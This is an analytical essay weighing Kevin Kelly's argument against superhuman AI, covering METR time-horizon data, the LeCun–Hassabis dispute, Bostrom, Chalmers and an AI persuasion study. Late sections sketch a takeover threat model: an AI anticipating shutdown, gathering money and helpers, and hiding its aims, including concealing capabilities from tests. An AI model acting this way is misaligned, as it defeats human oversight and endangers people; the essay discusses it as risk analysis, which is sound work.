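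*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) gives seven mock proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human. It appeared on 1 April 2017, about three weeks before Kelly's essay, so it can't have been a reply, though its co-author Max Tegmark, a physicist, is among the people Kelly named as taking the danger of AI seriously. The second proof applies Kelly's reasoning to size. "Human-level largeness" could mean a person's height, volume or weight, or even the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Since there are infinitely many ways to measure size, the proof goes, any future machine will surely be larger than us on some and smaller on others. According to a footnote, lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

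The joke works because a container ship is bigger than a person by every measure anyone would use. So the existence of many measures doesn't make comparison impossible. But the joke doesn't settle whether a future AI would be ahead on everything, like a container ship, or only on some things, like a lamp post, which is much taller than a person but much thinner. That depends on which abilities the particular AI has.

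Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Kelly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that a machine might exceed us in every relevant dimension, but we don't need to assume this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Russell pointed out that chimpanzees nevertheless now depend on us for their survival.

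Russell's example shows that a species can be ahead in one ability and still be under another's control, but it doesn't define "smarter" exactly. Kelly could accept what Russell wrote about chimpanzees and say that particular human abilities, such as language and planning, explain our power over them better than overall intelligence does. But he would then have to ask whether AIs might surpass us in those abilities, and the number of dimensions of intelligence doesn't determine that.

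### Is AI improving exponentially?

Kelly wrote that there was "zero evidence so far" that intelligence, by any measure, was increasing exponentially, that is, doubling at regular intervals. He said only the resources put into AI were growing that way. When he asked experts for evidence, they agreed that they had no way to measure intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that AI improves by levels, each of which takes an exponential increase in computation and complexity.

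METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has since produced a measure that does double, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks, then had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, they drew a curve of its chance of success against the time each task takes a person. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the length at which it reaches 50 per cent is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

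Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures from the series:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every four and a half months. In 2025, METR's researchers had estimated a doubling every seven months since 2019. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's published results, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3 times a year, while doubling every three and a half months means growing about ten times a year.

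The series starts with models from 2019, so it can't show that Kelly was wrong about the evidence in 2017, but it does make his statement out of date. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. Nobody can tell from the data when the growth will slow, because the early part of a curve that later flattens looks just like an exponential.

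Kelly could still object that a doubling of task length is not a doubling of intelligence. Task length has grown exponentially, but scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen at a steady rate over the same period. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The same progress can look different on two scales, just as an engineer can plot the same sound by its power or in decibels. We therefore can't say whether AI is becoming "twice as smart" without choosing a unit. This supports Kelly's complaint that we lack a metric for intelligence, but not his forecast, since the models completed much longer tasks whichever scale we use.

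METR's tasks also measure only part of what people do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

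Even within this set, the time a task takes a person only roughly predicts how hard it will be for a model. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The same model can therefore succeed consistently on one task and fail consistently on another that takes a person about as long, as we would expect if difficulty has more than one dimension.

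The numbers at the top of the series are also uncertain. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the estimates changed somewhat, though most stayed within the earlier margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the margin ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR could not say how far its ability extended because it had failed too few tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

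METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 and described them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks in the new set that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

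The update also included work that calls for judgement, and the models did badly at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train models on coding problems by having a program check millions of attempts and reward the successful ones, but nobody can automatically check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

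OpenAI's records of its own agents at work show a lower level of ability than METR's series. According to a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents therefore succeeded less than half the time on tasks far shorter than a working week.

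Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's series greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He is right that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor guide to how long a job an AI can do in an office. But OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rate in OpenAI's figures will understate the progress.

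### Trade-offs and all-round superiority

Kelly predicted that no single entity would do everything better than we do, based on the engineering rule that "you cannot optimize every dimension." This reasoning doesn't depend on whether "smarter" has a meaning. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, none of them very well. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

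The rule that specialists beat generalists at their own specialties doesn't prevent a general machine from outperforming people, who are generalists too. Suppose each unit of computing power adds one point to some ability. A person with 100 units, spread evenly over ten abilities, scores 10 in each. A machine with 1,000 units spread the same way scores 100 in each and beats the person at everything. A machine that used all 1,000 units for chess would easily beat the general machine at chess, so the trade-off is real, but the general machine would still beat the person.

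This example assumes that more computing power improves every ability, but some abilities may require a body, years of experience in one workplace, or a training method that nobody has found. So the example shows that all-round superiority is possible despite trade-offs, but not that anyone will achieve it.

The uneven performance of today's models also does not show that a trade-off is holding them back. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If a trade-off were the cause, getting better at one kind of work would have made the agents worse at the other. In the benchmark studies, models that did better on one test usually did better on the rest, even after one researcher corrected for their size. Trade-offs may start to matter more if developers run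 out of ways to make models better at everything at once.

The industrial record is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people have wanted one machine that can both cut steel and run a marathon, and separate machines were cheaper. Combining abilities in software avoids some of these costs, since a company can store many specialised programs on one computer and use whichever suits the job. The reader of The Intrinsic Perspective also commented that an AI can temporarily change its mental architecture to suit the task.

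Kelly similarly expected engineers to combine kinds of thinking into ever more complex societies of mind. But a society with a specialist for every job could be better than a person at all of them, even if no single member was. Kelly might not count such a society as "one entity", but that distinction probably wouldn't matter to the people who asked him about losing their jobs.

Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, backed Kelly in 2017 but later changed part of his view. He still thought true superintelligence was impossible, but he acknowledged that individual agents could now do well at several tasks without switching between separate modules, which he had assumed was necessary. He came to expect a general AI equivalent to humans in his lifetime.

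Kelly's conclusion was milder than his title. He admitted that he could be wrong, that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that the chance of a superhuman AI was greater than zero. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which is worth preparing for but shouldn't govern everything else we do, and he agreed that engineers should work on making AI friendly. He expected hundreds of new kinds of "extra-human" minds, outside our experience but not above us.

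### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Kelly placed human intelligence "in the corner somewhere" of the space of possible minds, as one very specific type among many. Yann LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued similarly against the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means an AI that can do whatever people can do. In a talk in Paris, recorded in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that Meta, where he then worked, preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence" because human intelligence is "quite specialized".

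In December 2025, LeCun went further on a podcast and called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that our sense of being general is an illusion. He said humans are terrible at chess because we can't remember enough positions to search through the possible moves, and that robots still can't do what any cat can.

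Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could, in theory, learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and large AI models both come close to this. He added that Magnus Carlsen may not play perfect chess, but it is amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747.

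Hassabis's definition is too easy to satisfy, because an old laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run a program that learns anything learnable. Kelly had made the same objection in 2017, writing that all computers are equivalent only if we ignore time. One of the mock proofs about supersized machines parodies a similar argument by claiming that humans already have "universal largeness", since we can always stand on a chair or on one another's shoulders. Hassabis's examples of chess and the 747 are better evidence, because people invented them with limited memory and time.

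In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They answer Hassabis that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their main example is Carlsen. He may be the best human chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that easily beats him, so they consider him good at chess only by human standards.

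The sliver of possible rules that humans can learn is certainly tiny. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 ones and zeros, and most rules that give a yes or no for each string have no description much shorter than the full list of answers, which no computer could store. But this limit applies equally to humans and to any machine anyone could build, so it can't show that humans are narrow compared with AIs, or that an AI couldn't be broader than a human. Nearly all those rules are also random noise, like most of the landscapes in the no-free-lunch theorems.

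Goldfeder and colleagues group definitions of AGI by their flaws. No system with finite resources could do well at every computable task. Matching human abilities wouldn't make a system general, because humans aren't general either. OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, can't be assessed because the list of tasks keeps growing. They propose aiming instead for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to outperform humans at any task we can do and can also learn useful tasks we can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

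Measuring how fast a system learns instead of what it can already do is a real change. Companies can train an AI for a known test, so its score may show little about how it would handle something new. According to a later report in The Decoder, LeCun has made this point with a saying based on Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. But measuring learning speed doesn't solve the problem of ranking. If one system learns a language in a day and welding in a year, and another does the reverse, someone has to decide how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues limit their definition to tasks that have "utility" and leave others to decide what that means.

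They agree with Kelly about specialists, arguing that an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry probably won't match a specialist at either task. Their best evidence is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures because DeepMind built and trained it for that one task. They add that training a model on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common but can hurt when the tasks compete.

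Yet their goal is a system that could surpass us at any task we do, which Kelly thought would not happen. The two positions conflict less if the system can be copied. A person who trains as a surgeon gives up years she could have spent on the cello. A company could copy one system that learns quickly, train one copy as a surgeon and another as a cellist, and keep both. Each copy would face Kelly's trade-off, but the company would still have a superhuman specialist for every job. Goldfeder and colleagues note that some current models already work a little like this, sending each question to a specialised part of themselves.

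So LeCun can reject general intelligence without rejecting superhuman AI. He doesn't fear superhuman AI because, he says, being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. His disagreement with Hassabis is also narrower than it sounded. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and both men doubted that large language models would lead there. They disagreed about whether human intelligence should be called general, and Goldfeder and colleagues could argue that it shouldn't only by stretching "general" to cover every possible problem.

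## Does either argument need a single scale?

Kelly attacked the single scale because he thought the fear of superhuman AI depended on it, and writers on AI risk gave him some reason to think so by drawing intelligence as a line. But a writer can draw that line without making an argument that depends on it. The table lists the main steps of both arguments and marks the ones that involve ranking minds.

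| Argument | Premise | Does it rank minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Minds vary so widely that an AI need not have human goals | No |
| Risk | Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal | Yes |
| Risk | AIs with very different goals will have reason to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on | No, but the AI must be able to plan |
| Risk | People will build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and it may build better ones | Yes |
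| Risk | That machine could get its way against us | No, it concerns power |
| Myth | "Smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence has many dimensions | It denies that anyone can |
| Myth | No mind is general-purpose, and no design can be best at everything | No |
| Myth | Human thought costs too much to copy in silicon | No |
| Myth | Every dimension of intelligence has a limit | No |
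| Myth | Progress needs more than intelligence | In Kelly's wording, yes |

Only one of Kelly's premises depends on rejecting the single scale. His points about cost, limits and progress would be just as strong or weak if intelligence were a single quantity, like temperature. He ranks minds himself when he imagines physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, though he could have said instead that they reason faster and remember more. Two premises of the argument for AI risk refer to more or less intelligence, and they may or may not need a single scale.

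### Yudkowsky's line and Bostrom's graph

In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky describes a graph he often drew in lectures. He began with a horizontal line that ran from "village idiot" to Einstein, the range of minds people meet in everyday life. Then he drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long empty stretch to their right. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said of this version that Einstein should be far off to the right.

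Yudkowsky put the two men side by side because they are close together "in the space of brain designs", since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But similarity of design is a poor guide to position on a scale of ability. A mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and two cyclists with nearly identical bodies can finish a race an hour apart. Hofstadter may have been thinking of achievement, where Einstein is far ahead of almost everybody. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hofstadter could show that the other was wrong without saying what the line measured.

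Yudkowsky mainly wanted to show that the best human need not be anywhere near the best possible mind, and he can make that point by looking at one ability at a time. For example, he mentions that people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. *plenty of room above us*, a web page that repeats his comparison, attributes human limits to accidents such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull fits through the birth canal. Those accidents don't constrain machines, whether or not anyone can combine arithmetic, memory and other abilities into one score.

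In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) used both a single scale and a list of domains. He compared AI progress to a train that is likely to rush straight through "Humanville Station", and a later graph shows a machine's capability climbing past a human baseline, then past the combined intellect of humanity. But he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Applying this definition means comparing the machine with people domain by domain. Since a superintelligence would outperform people in nearly every domain, nobody would need to choose how much weight to give each one.

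The definition covers only a machine that has clearly surpassed us. The graph must also rank the machines that come before it, but a machine could spend years ahead of us in forty domains and behind in ten without ever being at "human level". Bostrom reported that some researchers thought the phrase ill-defined or misleading. The surveys he relied on avoided part of the problem by asking about a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, but that standard is also a list rather than a single scale.

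Even the size of an improvement depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, from an online reading group on the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. It is unclear what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten.

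### Goals without a level of intelligence

If intelligence is a set of abilities rather than a single quantity, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis becomes the claim that almost any set of abilities can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom described intelligence and goals as two axes, but goals have no natural order. Counting grains of sand, for example, ranks neither above nor below calculating digits of pi. His thesis therefore already treats goals as an unranked collection, and it can treat abilities the same way.

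The exceptions are clearer with a list of abilities. Bostrom's exception for very simple systems was about memory, one of the abilities on the list. There would be other exceptions of this kind. For example, a machine that can't tell people from furniture can't have the goal of making people happy, however well it plans.

Some abilities might also come with a motive. If understanding someone's distress means feeling a little of it, a mind that understands distress will care about it at least slightly. This is compatible with the risk argument, which requires the thesis only for abilities that make an AI dangerous. A con man can tell what frightens his victim without sharing the fear, and predicting people in that way is enough to manipulate them. Bostrom also noted that an agent could be superintelligent without reasoning well in every domain.

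He treated abilities separately when he discussed what an AI would want. He argued that many agents would have reason to improve their own thinking, but that which improvements are worth having depends on the agent's goals and situation. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

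### An explosion in one ability

The premise that machines will build better machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than us at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would design a more intelligent one. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers developed this into an argument that moves from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, and then to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. He acknowledged that the argument requires intelligence to be comparable between systems. He pointed out that if it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one.

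Chalmers then restated the argument without using the concept of intelligence. This version requires an ability, which he called G, such that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming might be one such ability. The argument also requires an ability H that we care about, such as some kind of reasoning, which rises at least slightly when G rises enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G will grow from one generation of systems to the next and H will grow with it, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this.

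Suppose each system builds a successor that is 10 per cent better at programming. After 25 generations, programming ability will have grown nearly elevenfold. Chalmers considered diminishing returns, where a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case the total improvement levels off at about 21 per cent. Whether there is an explosion depends on which pattern holds for programming, and people can investigate that without ranking minds.

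In this version, every ability we care about needs its own connection to G. Chalmers thought the connection was more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and warned that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. But the connection only has to hold in one type of system that someone can build. It can also be indirect, as when a programmer who plays chess badly writes a program that beats every grandmaster.

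### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to drop the labels narrow AI, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence because together they suggest three points on a single scale. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the word "hyperintelligent" for both superintelligence and what she calls savant systems, which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. She counts chatbots such as ChatGPT as savant systems.

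Schneider describes a common standard for AGI that requires a system to be indistinguishable from a normal human in ordinary cognitive tasks. Developers would have to make savant systems worse at some things to meet it. Anyone who expects a humanlike AI to arrive first, as a warning that superintelligence is near, may therefore never get that warning.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the term "savant" as a stereotype, and they introduce their own terms. A *familiar* intelligence thinks as we do, and a *strange* one doesn't. Familiarity means similarity to us, so a strange mind is neither higher nor lower than ours. A system is outwardly familiar if it behaves like us, and inwardly familiar if it also works like us inside. Turing's imitation game tests only outward familiarity. They consider a dog more familiar than an octopus, and an octopus more familiar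 than any AI, because the octopus at least has to find food and a mate.

They object to "human level" as a milestone partly because people keep moving it. Mastery of chess seemed a pinnacle of intellect until machines achieved it. They also ask why the standard shouldn't be apes, which presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. Their central objection is that the weights behind an overall score are arbitrary. They consider adding a rule that gives a low overall score to any system that is hopeless at an important kind of task, but the designer would still have to decide which tasks are important and how harsh the rule should be.

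We also choose the surroundings in which we judge a mind. A server running a language model can do nothing in a desert without power, and we could carry out few of our own plans in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like Legg and Hutter, define intelligence in terms of achieving goals in environments, so the choice of environments partly determines which mind looks intelligent.

They go further and predict that people will probably stay better at something as long as AIs have a different architecture from ours. A different architecture doesn't guarantee that. A pocket calculator, for example, works nothing like an abacus and is faster at every sum. Their prediction is plausible for abilities that depend on having a human body or a human life, but it is about particular abilities and doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions.

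The argument directly affects testing. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-labeling program confidently mislabels it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that such programs had built a "Potemkin village", a façade that works on ordinary pictures without any grasp of the concepts behind them. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see.

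Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. If minds could be ranked on a single scale, one absurd error, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, would show that a system was far below us. Otherwise, the error shows only a specific weakness, and a brilliant score on one test shows only that a machine is good at that test.

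This advice is sound for single results, but a hundred failures on unrelated tasks would still be good evidence against broad ability. A blind spot can also matter more than breadth to someone who depends on the system. A self-driving car that can't read road signs with stickers on them is dangerous, even if it does everything else well. In the debate about risk, the advice means that a model's inability to count the letters in a word shouldn't reassure anyone that it can't break into a bank's computers.

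### Which abilities would have to exceed ours?

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, states the orthogonality thesis in terms of "cognitive abilities" and doesn't mention a level. A separate premise is that a superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to control everything on earth, including people. That premise doesn't include the claim that it would be better than us at everything.

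To take control against our wishes, an AI would have to foresee that people might switch it off, plan over months, get money, computers or human helpers, and hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it. It would not have to write better novels or design better shoes than we do. So even if Kelly is right that no one entity will do everything better than we do, an AI might still have all the abilities it would need to take control.

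An AI also doesn't have to exceed the best human at every ability on the list. Its abilities only have to be good enough to overcome the defenses it faces, and a thousand copies of a competent hacker, working day and night, might find a way in that one expert would miss. An AI with only some of these abilities could still do harm if someone misused it. A system that writes highly persuasive messages but can't plan beyond the next reply is unlikely to seize anything itself, but it gives whoever operates it a powerful tool.

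### A measured case: persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested one of these abilities in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Nearly 7,000 people took part in almost 19,000 conversations across four preregistered experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

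The human persuaders were tough opponents. Some had come through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings, compared with the unrelated chat.

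| Persuader | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI slowed to human speed | about 10 points |
| AI | 13 to 14 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool. It showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind and what the AI would have written in their place. The small improvement afterwards could have been due to chance. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none did better than the AI's average.

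Most of the AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

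The result complicates the idea that a dangerous machine must be smarter than us. Chalmers stipulated that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. By that definition, much of the AI's advantage in these experiments wasn't superior intelligence, but that advantage still changed people's minds. In the fourth experiment, the canvassers and the AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

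The effects mostly faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

The participants were paid volunteers who talked by text to a stranger about matters in which they had little at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators, friends or people speaking face to face might do better against an AI. It is also much easier to persuade someone to rate a policy higher, or to give up a few pence, than to persuade a security guard to risk prison. So the study shows that AI is better than experts at one kind of persuasion, but the risk argument may depend on a different kind.

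### The skeptic's best reply

If danger depends on particular abilities, a skeptic can ask for evidence that a machine will have each one. Kelly's opponents can't use a rising curve of "intelligence" to show that a machine will be able to hide its plans, because the curve may reflect gains in other abilities. Bostrom agreed that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously should not rest on fitting curves to past economic growth. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack sufficient support, including in the work of Chalmers and Bostrom.

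The persuasion study is a good example of the evidence a skeptic should want. Earlier AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and one built for debating couldn't match professional debaters. The researchers had to run the experiment to find out that this had changed. They then slowed the AI down and found that its advantage came mostly from the number of claims it made. A general index of AI progress would not have revealed the source of that advantage.

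The correlations between benchmark scores give the other side some reason to extrapolate, since a model that improves at programming and reasoning will probably improve at other things too. But the correlations are weaker evidence about abilities that nobody has tested, and tests of separate abilities don't show that one system can combine them in a long plan.

Some abilities on the list are also hard to demonstrate safely, or at all. Researchers can measure persuasion with volunteers and hacking on isolated computers. An AI that was good at concealing its aims might conceal that ability too, so a test that found nothing would be ambiguous. The skeptic's demand for proof is fair for persuasion, but proof of concealment could come too late to help.

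The same standard applies to reassuring arguments. Someone who says we are safe because AIs can't plan over months has named a particular ability, and has to show that the newest systems still lack it.
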